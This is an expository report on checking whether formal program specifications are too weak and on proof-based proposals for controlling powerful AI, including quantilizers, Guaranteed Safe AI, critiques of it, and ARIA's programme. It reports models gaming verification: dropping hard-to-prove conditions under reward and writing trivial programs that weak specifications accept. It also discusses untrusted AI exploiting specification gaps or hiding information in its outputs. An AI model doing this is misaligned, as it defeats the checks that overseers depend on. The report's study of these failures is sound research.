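Suppose a program should return the largest element of an array, and its specification is "the result is greater than or equal to every element". For the array 3, 7, 5, the specification accepts the correct output, 7, but it also accepts 100. A program that always returned the largest number the computer can store would pass verification. Adding the condition "the result occurs in the array" fixes this.

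| Output for 3, 7, 5 | At least every element | Occurs in the array | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | yes | yes | yes |
| 100 | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | no |

The missing condition also matters to programs that call this one, because verifiers usually check a caller using only the called program's specification, not its code. Suppose a caller uses this program to find the highest exam score and then looks up who achieved it. Nobody can prove from the weak specification that such a student exists, even if the code always returns a score that some student achieved.

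The repaired specification must still cover empty arrays, which have no element to return. Its author can exclude them with a precondition or choose a special result such as −1. Many of the disagreements in CLEVER were about inputs like this. In some languages, a program can also overwrite its input. It could then satisfy the specification by replacing every element with 0 and returning 0, which occurs in the altered array and is at least as large as every element. To prevent this, the specification must also require that the array stays the same.

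### Five tests, in order

A reviewer can test a specification as follows:

1. Look for conditions that are trivial or that ignore part of the input or output.
2. Check known right and wrong outputs against the specification alone.
3. Alter the program and see whether the proof still succeeds.
4. Strengthen the specification and see whether the original program still meets it.
5. Where there should be only one right output, prove that the specification allows only one.

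The first two tests don't need a finished program, so the reviewer can run them before anyone writes code.

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents tools for tests 1 and 4 and a method for writing test 2 by hand. The tools and method are for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The researchers tried them on six verified systems and found ten specification bugs, all of which the systems' developers confirmed.

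| Test that gave the first hint | Bugs | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial or incomplete conditions | 5 | A logic solver (2), an Ethereum specification (1), Amazon's encryption library (2) |
| Known outputs | 3 | QBFT, a blockchain protocol |
| Strengthened specification | 2 | A protocol for Ethereum validators (1), a file server (1) |

### Trivial conditions and known outputs

The first test is easy to run because a program can do it by reading the specification, without running the verifier. The checker that Goldweber and colleagues built gives a serious warning if the postconditions ignore the input or don't constrain the output, and a milder one if they constrain only part of the output. For sorting, the specification "The output is in order" gets a serious warning because it doesn't mention the input. "The result is at least every element" gets no warning, so this test would miss the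 error in the array example.

The checker found four of the five bugs through its milder warnings. They concerned outputs with many fields, some of which the specification left out. In Amazon's library, the specifications for encryption and decryption were so loose that a program could have returned a single zero byte for every input. The library's actual code appeared to be correct.

Goldweber and colleagues test a specification against known outputs by writing a small claim for the verifier to prove, much like a test lemma for a Lean definition. For the array example, the claim could be that the specification rejects the output 100 for the input 3, 7, 5. If the verifier can't prove this, the tester tries the opposite claim, that the specification accepts 100, and a proof of that confirms the bug. If the verifier can prove neither claim, it probably needs more help with the proof.

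As with definitions, the tests should include right outputs as well as wrong ones. A specification that requires the result to be greater than every element rejects 100 for an array that contains 100, but it also rejects 7 for the array 3, 7, 5. Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 claims for five small specifications with deliberate errors, and the claims exposed every error. Only 21 claims needed extra proof steps, which averaged fewer than two lines per claim.

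The same method exposed a more complicated problem in QBFT, which lets computers agree on the contents of a blockchain even if some of them are malicious. Its safety proof relies on a specification of what an attacker can do. That specification was too strict, because it stopped attackers from forwarding some of the signed approvals they had received, and also too loose, because it let them use honest computers' approvals they had never received. The specification of the function that creates new blocks was also too loose. These errors hid one another. When Goldweber and colleagues corrected the overly strict rule, the safety proof failed, and they constructed a sequence of events that violated the safety property.

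### Altering the program

The third test, mutation testing, applies the idea behind coverage metrics to programs. If an altered version of the program, called a mutant, behaves differently and still passes verification, the specification allows both behaviours. In the array example, a mutant that adds 1 to the final result returns 8 for the array 3, 7, 5. It passes when the specification only requires the result to be at least as large as every element, but fails when the result must also occur in the array.

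A mutant can also pass because it behaves exactly like the original. Suppose a program keeps the largest value it has seen and replaces it whenever a new element is larger. Changing "larger" to "larger or equal" never changes the result, so this mutant reveals nothing about the specification. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) generated 118,458 mutants of 794 Dafny programs. The specifications were good at detecting them. A sample of the surviving mutants revealed five weaknesses, but someone had to sort through the survivors to find these weaknesses.

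*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) automated that step by running the original and the surviving mutants on generated inputs. If a mutant's output differs from the original's, the mutant and the input together prove that the specification is weak, and anyone can check this by running both programs. One test program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a mutant that always returned 0 passed verification. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returned 462.

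Replacing the whole program with default outputs such as 0 is a crude mutation, but a good one to try first. In a sample of 491 programs, it exposed 69% of the weak specifications, although it produced only 0.6% of the mutants.

The share of mutants that a specification rejects is a less reliable measure of its strength. Silva and colleagues' tool could calculate this share for 324 programs whose specifications it could not prove weak or strong. When they later classified these specifications by other means, 61 of the 72 strong ones had surviving mutants, and 21 of the weak ones had none. A mutant can fail verification because the proof hints written for the original code no longer fit, even if the specification allows the mutant's behavior.

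### Altering the specification

The fourth test makes the specification stricter without changing the program. If the program still passes, it does more than the original specification requires, and the developer has to decide whether the extra behavior was intended. For example, a correct program for finding the largest element of an array still passes after someone adds the requirement "the result occurs in the array", though it may need a few more proof hints. This shows that the original specification left something out.

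Goldweber and colleagues' tool makes one small change to the specification at a time, such as replacing ≤ with <. It discards changes that leave the specification equivalent or weaker, or make it vacuous, and reruns the full proof on the rest. Such small changes can't add a whole missing condition like "occurs in the array", so the reviewer still has to think of it.

Across all the specifications the researchers tested, 61 altered versions survived, 13 of which they judged to be false alarms. By examining survivors, they found that a file-server specification would have accepted a server that always returns an error. The developers already knew about this problem and considered it subtle, but someone unfamiliar with the system found it in one or two hours. Runs take longer for large proofs, and those for QBFT took 80 to 162 minutes each on a cluster of 21 servers.

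This test compares the specification with the program, so it can miss an error that both contain. If the developer forgot a requirement in both, the program will fail a stricter specification that includes it, just as it would fail a wrong one.

### Proving that only one output is allowed

For a task with one right answer, the strongest test is to prove that the specification determines the output. Silva and colleagues write a short program that calls the original twice with the same input, then try to prove with Dafny that the two results are equal. Dafny uses only the original's specification, not its code, so the proof succeeds only if the specification guarantees equal results.

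Let y₁ and y₂ be two results that the repaired specification allows for the same array. Both occur in the array, and each is at least as large as every element, so y₁ ≥ y₂ and y₂ ≥ y₁, which means they are equal. The proof fails without the condition that the result occurs in the array, because y₁ could then be 7 and y₂ could be 100.

Silva and colleagues call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. They classified the specifications of 3,910 verified Dafny programs from two benchmarks, and found 587 strong and 3,323 (85%) weak. The creators of the larger benchmark had asked a language model for both a strong and a weak specification of each problem, so the 85% is not an estimate for software in general. A tool classified 91% of the specifications automatically, and an agent running Claude Sonnet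 5 then produced evidence for all but four of the rest, for about $90. A separate program checked this evidence using Dafny, so nobody had to trust the agent.

In the larger benchmark, 359 single-program files had the label "strong", but 252 of their specifications (70%) were weak. People had labelled the smaller benchmark and did much better, but about 10% of the specifications they considered strong were weak. Reading a specification is evidently not a reliable way to tell whether it fully determines the output.

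A strong specification can still be wrong. For one program in the smaller benchmark, the specification allowed exactly one output for every input, but it was not the output the English description called for. Checking known outputs could have exposed this error, but a uniqueness proof could not. The uniqueness method also assumes that the program always gives the same output for the same input, so it does not apply to randomized programs.

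Weak specifications also occur unintentionally. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports a manual inspection of a random sample of tasks that language models had solved by writing verified programs. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. The models sometimes wrote trivial programs when a weak specification allowed them. The inspectors judged the specifications by reading them, so they may have missed some weak ones.

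### Rewarding models for stronger specifications

Developers who train a model to write specifications need an automatic measure of specification strength, because the verifier accepts trivial specifications. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to add specifications to existing Dafny programs. (*Re:Form* is unrelated to *ReForm*, the study of Lean translations.) When they rewarded a model only for valid syntax and passing verification, it learned to leave out conditions that were hard to prove. More of its specifications passed, but fewer were as strong as the reference specifications.

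Yan and colleagues then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as the reference. To earn it, a specification had to permit every input that the reference permits, and its postcondition had to imply the reference's postcondition for those inputs. This stopped the decline in strength, though slightly fewer specifications passed. Their largest model passed verification on 14.0% of 300 difficult programs, compared with 8.3% before reinforcement learning.

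This reward stops increasing once the model matches the reference, which may be weak. Huang and colleagues give the example of a program that searches a list for a name. The reference required only that if the program reports "found", a matching item exists, so a program that always reports "not found" would pass. A model trained with a reward like that of Yan and colleagues added a requirement that the program report "found" if the first item matches. That earned the full reward, although the specification still did not cover matches further down the list.

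Huang and colleagues instead reward a model for each wrong output that its specification rejects. They run the program on an input, record its output, and have another model propose wrong outputs that a weak specification might accept. For a program that finds the largest element of 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, these include 100, the sum 14 and the non-maximal element 3. If a specification passes verification and rejects k of n wrong outputs, its reward is

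0.5 + 0.5 × k/n.

A specification that fails verification gets a reward of at most 0.2, and a trivial one such as "true" gets 0. In the search example, the reference specification rejected 2 of 8 wrong outputs, the specification that covered only the first item rejected 5, and the one written by the model trained with the new reward rejected all 8.

After this training, a model's specifications for 232 longer programs rejected 24% of wrong outputs, up from 18%, and 10% of the specifications passed verification, up from about 5%. The model had only 7 billion parameters, so these low figures are a poor guide to what current systems can do. Huang and colleagues also trained a smaller model without the reward for passing verification. Its specifications rejected more wrong outputs, but they passed verification less often than before reinforcement learning. A specification that rejects every output,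 including the right one, would score perfectly if tested only on wrong outputs.

### When the program may be wrong

The reward based on wrong outputs treats the program's actual output as correct. That is reasonable for describing a trusted program but not for finding bugs in a new one. Suppose a developer writes "the result is positive" and the program sometimes returns 0. A tool that treats this output as correct will translate the sentence as "result ≥ 0", which hides a bug if the developer meant "result > 0".

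*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) avoids this assumption. A model writes five formal versions of an English sentence, and a fuzzer runs the program on generated inputs to see which versions hold. A model also scores a back-translation of each version against the original, clause by clause. The tool keeps the best-scoring version that the program satisfies and the best-scoring one that it violates. It then looks for a case where the two differ and asks the user what should happen. In the example, it would ask whether 0 is an acceptable result.

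The tool's evaluation used 541 tasks from 22 Java classes. On the 416 main tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder's first answer was right 75% of the time. When the tool used the same model, 92% of the answers it returned were right, but it returned no answer for some tasks, so the share of all tasks with a right answer hardly changed. The tool is mainly useful for knowing when to trust a translation.

The tool did worse on 66 assertions that were deliberately false of the program. Qwen2.5-Coder's first answer was right for 11 of them, but the tool returned a right answer for only 5. The researchers suggest that models are biased towards assertions that look valid, which would make them less useful for finding bugs. The tests also simulated the user with a program that had the right answer, whereas a real developer might make mistakes.

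### When a loose specification is right

Stronger specifications can help find more bugs even without a proof. In *What Good Are Strong Specifications?*, Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues (2012) strengthened the specifications of a data-structure library that programmers had used for more than 20 years. Random testing against the new specifications found twice as many bugs as testing against the old ones. The specifications grew from 0.2 to 0.46 times the size of the code.

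One of the bugs was in a routine that inserts one list into another. The old specification required the lengths to add up and the current position to stay the same, but did not constrain where the new elements went. Inserting "un" before the first letter of "fold" should give "unfold", but the routine gave "funold". That result has the right length, so only the stronger specification exposed the error.

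Some specifications should allow more than one output, though. Suppose a program searches the list 3, 7, 7, 9 for the number 7 and returns its position. If the user just needs any position that holds a 7, the specification should allow both 2 and 3. Requiring the first position would reject an ordinary binary search, which may return either one, and the developer would have to write and verify extra code that the user doesn't need. In such cases, the reviewer can adapt the uniqueness test by proving that any two allowed positions hold the same value, instead of proving that the positions are equal.

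Polikarpova and colleagues use completeness as a safeguard against forgetting an important property, but they do not require it. Their specification of a general container records which elements it holds and how many times each occurs, but not their order, because order matters only for some containers, such as lists. Developers can then reuse the specification for many kinds of container. Requiring a fixed order would rule out some of these, and programmers might start to rely on that order, making the code harder to change later.

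A specification that is too strict also wastes effort on failed proofs, as in mathematics. Goldweber and colleagues point out that when a proof fails, the developer has to look for the fault in the code, the proof and the specification.

Descriptions of attackers, by contrast, should be loose, because a looser description allows more kinds of attack and a safety proof that relies on it guarantees more. This explains 11 of the 13 false alarms in the fourth test, which came from QBFT's description of the attacker. The proof still succeeded with a more restricted attacker, but restricting the attacker would have made the proof guarantee less. The description should still exclude things that a real attacker cannot do, such as forging an honest computer's signature, because otherwise a safe protocol may be impossible to prove safe.

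## Relying on proof-checked answers for AI safety

Anyone can check a formal proof without trusting the person or machine that wrote it. One proposal for using powerful AI systems safely would therefore let them search without restraint where a trustworthy checker exists, and restrict them to milder optimization everywhere else. Gaps in the specification then matter more than in ordinary verification, because the system that writes the proof may be searching for them.

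### What milder optimization costs

A quantilizer ranks a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might choose, by how well they score. It then picks at random from the best fraction, such as the top 1%, instead of taking the single best action. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her results.

A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of actions makes any given action at most 100 times as likely as it was in the original range. If one ordinary action in a million would cause a disaster, the quantilizer's chance of causing one is at most 1 in 10,000, however badly someone designed the score. Taylor proved the same kind of bound for expected costs.

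The same factor limits what the system can achieve. If an ordinary attempt at an open conjecture has a one-in-a-billion chance of being a correct proof, the quantilizer's chance is at most 1 in 10 million. A prover that searches freely has no such limit, and its failed attempts do no harm because the kernel rejects them. Restricting the prover would therefore give up many potential proofs for little extra safety, which makes the split attractive.

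Quantilizers have their own problems. MIRI notes that they behave poorly in repeated games. Each choice from the top 10% can make a harmful action up to ten times as likely, and these factors multiply, so ten choices can make a harmful sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely. Someone also has to supply the ordinary actions that quantilizers choose from. *Explained Simply*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions asking many people to do the task and training a model on their solutions. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, an author working on a related idea called training quantilizers an open problem.

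### A checker for actions in the world

Most of what people want from AI is neither a theorem nor a program, so some researchers want to extend proof checking to actions in the physical world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
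- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

One proposed example is an AI system that screens DNA sequences before a machine makes them. The world model relates a molecule's structure to disease, the specification sets a maximum risk of harmful use, and the verifier must show that each sequence's risk is within that limit.

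The guarantee can be a probability that allows for errors in the model. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan that provably stays safe for n steps in the model should stay safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, this bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a system could run for a limited time and then shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

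*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building the check into hardware. Chips, drones and DNA synthesizers would run only programs that come with a proof of compliance. An untrusted AI system could write both the program and the proof, because the checker can be very small. One for the proof language MetaMath has 300 lines of Python.

In "Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI", Tegmark and Omohundro argue that AI can be controlled only if its safety is mathematically proven. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful adversary may find. The argument applies only to properties that somebody has written down.

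### Where the specification would come from

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a specification on a scale from level 0, which is having none, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. The table lists the levels in between that use formal logic, with a likely weakness of each.

| Level | How people obtain the specification | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
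| 3 | They write limited safety properties by hand | Other harms remain possible |
| 4 | They write the overall logic, and neural networks supply concepts that are hard to define | The AI system may find cases that the networks misjudge |
| 5 | AI writes the parts, and people audit all of them | Auditors may overlook a missing requirement |
| 6 | They write comprehensive safety properties by hand | The work is slow, and the result may still be incomplete |

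Another option is to learn the specification from people's choices, but even unlimited data usually fits more than one account of what people want. Specifying a whole system can be easier than specifying its parts. For example, nobody can define exactly which images show a pedestrian, but engineers can specify that a car must not hit anything.

Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that it doesn't have to keep optimizing for more safety. This helps with Goodhart's law, but a system that selects plans that use fewer resources will still tend to skip unspecified precautions.

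Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of the specification and AI to check that it includes every desirable property. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could propose specifications, criticize them and find cases where two candidates differ. Finding such cases seems the safest of these uses, because a person can judge each case without trusting the AI that found it. When an AI critic reports no gaps, people have to trust that it looked properly and did not hide any.

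Dalrymple and colleagues also sketch how to train a model to translate mathematics into formal language. They would count a translation as correct if a prover can prove it and it helps to prove other statements, as the original does. This would filter out most trivial statements, but a translation can pass both tests and still state a different theorem from the original.

### Incomplete models

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers verified that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would not fail from its own bugs, but they did not prove that the lander would land safely. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, according to an analysis he cites. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from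 50% to about 40%.

Biology is much harder to model. Dickson thinks the only way to predict precisely how a new virus affects people is to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose both the broader check on the risk of any sequence and a narrower version, a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that they had proposed only the narrower version. That version needs no model of the human body, since the machine can compare each order with a list. But it doesn't stop anyone from making a dangerous virus that is not on the list, and a powerful AI system might be able to design one.

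Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, it may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which is enough if the equipment is safe at any lower temperature. Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues would have the model include a range of possible behaviour for each person, and the verifier would have to show that the plan is safe for all of it.

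The difficulty is making the range wide enough to be right but narrow enough to be useful. One commenter asked Ammann how anyone could build such a model of human psychology. If the model of a chatbot's user allows every reaction a person might have, it includes some harmful ones, so the verifier will reject almost any advice.

Ammann also recommends monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup controller if the world stops matching the model. Another commenter, responding to her reply, liked the idea but said it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That seems unfair, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, which the monitor tests. But the monitor can't detect a requirement missing from the specification. If a plan harms people in a way the specification permits, the world may still behave just as the model predicted.

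### Harms that nobody specified

Dickson doubts that people can define some harms at all. An authentic photograph presented out of context can mislead people, so a chatbot could spread misinformation without making a false statement.

A comment on Dickson's essay shows that the problem exists even in software, where everything is digital and exact. A programmer can prove that a program has no buffer overflows, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. But suppose the requirement is that the program never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server. An attack may consist entirely of requests that look normal, so the specification would have to describe every way other systems can break. Forbidding programs to affect anything else would be safe but would make most of them useless.

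Strong optimization makes such omissions more dangerous because it rewards plans that exploit them. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a specification may need to be highly accurate to remain reliable when a system is good at planning.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with narrow properties, such as making it impossible to log in to a machine without the right credentials, which they call "quite easy" to specify. But a machine that lets in someone with a stolen password still meets that specification, because that person has the right credentials.

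Another suggestion is to use conservative specifications, which reject anything that people cannot show to be safe. For example, a DNA synthesizer could make only sequences from an approved list. This would block unlisted viruses, but it would also block new medicines until somebody approved them. Conservative specifications are therefore most practical when a wrong rejection does little harm.

Omohundro replied in the comments that engineers should design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. He said he was focused on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. The person he was answering considered this a useful supplement, but pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure.

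Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but thought it would help with models and specifications too late to matter. He was right about proofs, as Claude's work on the 123 software libraries shows. The evidence on specifications is less clear. The newest AI models seldom mistranslate textbook theorems, but they may not do as well with a specification of harm, which nobody has stated as exactly as a textbook states a theorem.

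Some critics consider verification worthwhile but think it covers too little. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider this a substitute for other safety work. He also thinks developers who built only such tools instead of generally capable AI could not compete. Ammann claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it will solve every risk from AI.

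### Three tasks compared

Whether it is safe to let a system search freely depends partly on how short and stable the specification is.

| | Number-theory conjecture | Memory safety of a library | "This plan harms no one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the specification | Often one line, plus standard definitions | A short property, plus a model of the processor and operating system | Unknown |
| What could change it | Almost nothing, once the Lean version is fixed | New hardware or a new operating system | New knowledge, new circumstances or different views of harm |
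| What people do with the output | Check the proof, then keep or discard it | Run the code | Carry out the plan |
| Result of a gap | Credit for the wrong theorem | A security hole | Harm that nobody had ruled out |

People need only the checker's verdict on the conjecture. They can throw the proof away, so it does not matter what else an untrusted system put in it. But people run a library's code, and memory safety alone does not make code from an untrusted system safe, because a program with no memory errors can still send a user's passwords to a stranger.

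A commenter asked Ammann whether her proposal amounts to limiting powerful systems to tasks where people can verify "soundness and uniqueness". If only one output is acceptable, a system can't hide anything in its choice of output. A specification that sets the exact answer a library must give to every input therefore offers much more protection than one that only requires memory safety. But the code can still leak information through how long it takes to run.

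No such specification exists for the harmless plan. Taken literally, "harms no one" rules out building a hospital, because the construction traffic might injure somebody. A limit on the probability of harm avoids this problem, but people then have to agree on the limit and on what the plan should be compared with. If it is compared with doing nothing, a hospital system that ignores every alarm counts as adding no risk. For tasks like this, the proposal leaves only milder optimization and human judgment.

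### ARIA's programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas in this report is a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its aims have changed considerably since 2024. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, originally wanted to show that powerful AI could do valuable work while acting only through a verified "gatekeeper". He hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only in that way.

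In late 2025, the programme cancelled its plan to fund specialized AI for the purpose. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon by default. The £18 million for this work went instead to software tools for modelling and proof. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, reports that ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. One reason was that AI had advanced faster than expected, and the programme could no longer assume that dangerous models would stay out of public hands.

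*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al.) suggested training a prover only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would know little about the outside world and have little potential to seek power. But many of the large proofs of 2026 were produced by general-purpose models such as Claude. People can still check these proofs, but they can't rely on the models knowing little about the world.

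Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann writes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. She cites an earlier US military programme in which verified components, including some on a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers.

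ARIA is backing eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of production software and hardware. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A later round, with a deadline of 31 October 2026, offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The May 2026 funding call also invited teams to attack the verified systems, which could expose gaps that no proof would reveal.

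Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme is developing tools to help people write and audit them. For one project on pharmaceutical supply chains, researchers interviewed more than 80 professionals and then built models of the industry's processes. Another part of the programme studies how the people affected by a system could agree on which risks are acceptable. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann says it is still an open question how much its results will depend on the AI systems being aligned and reliable.
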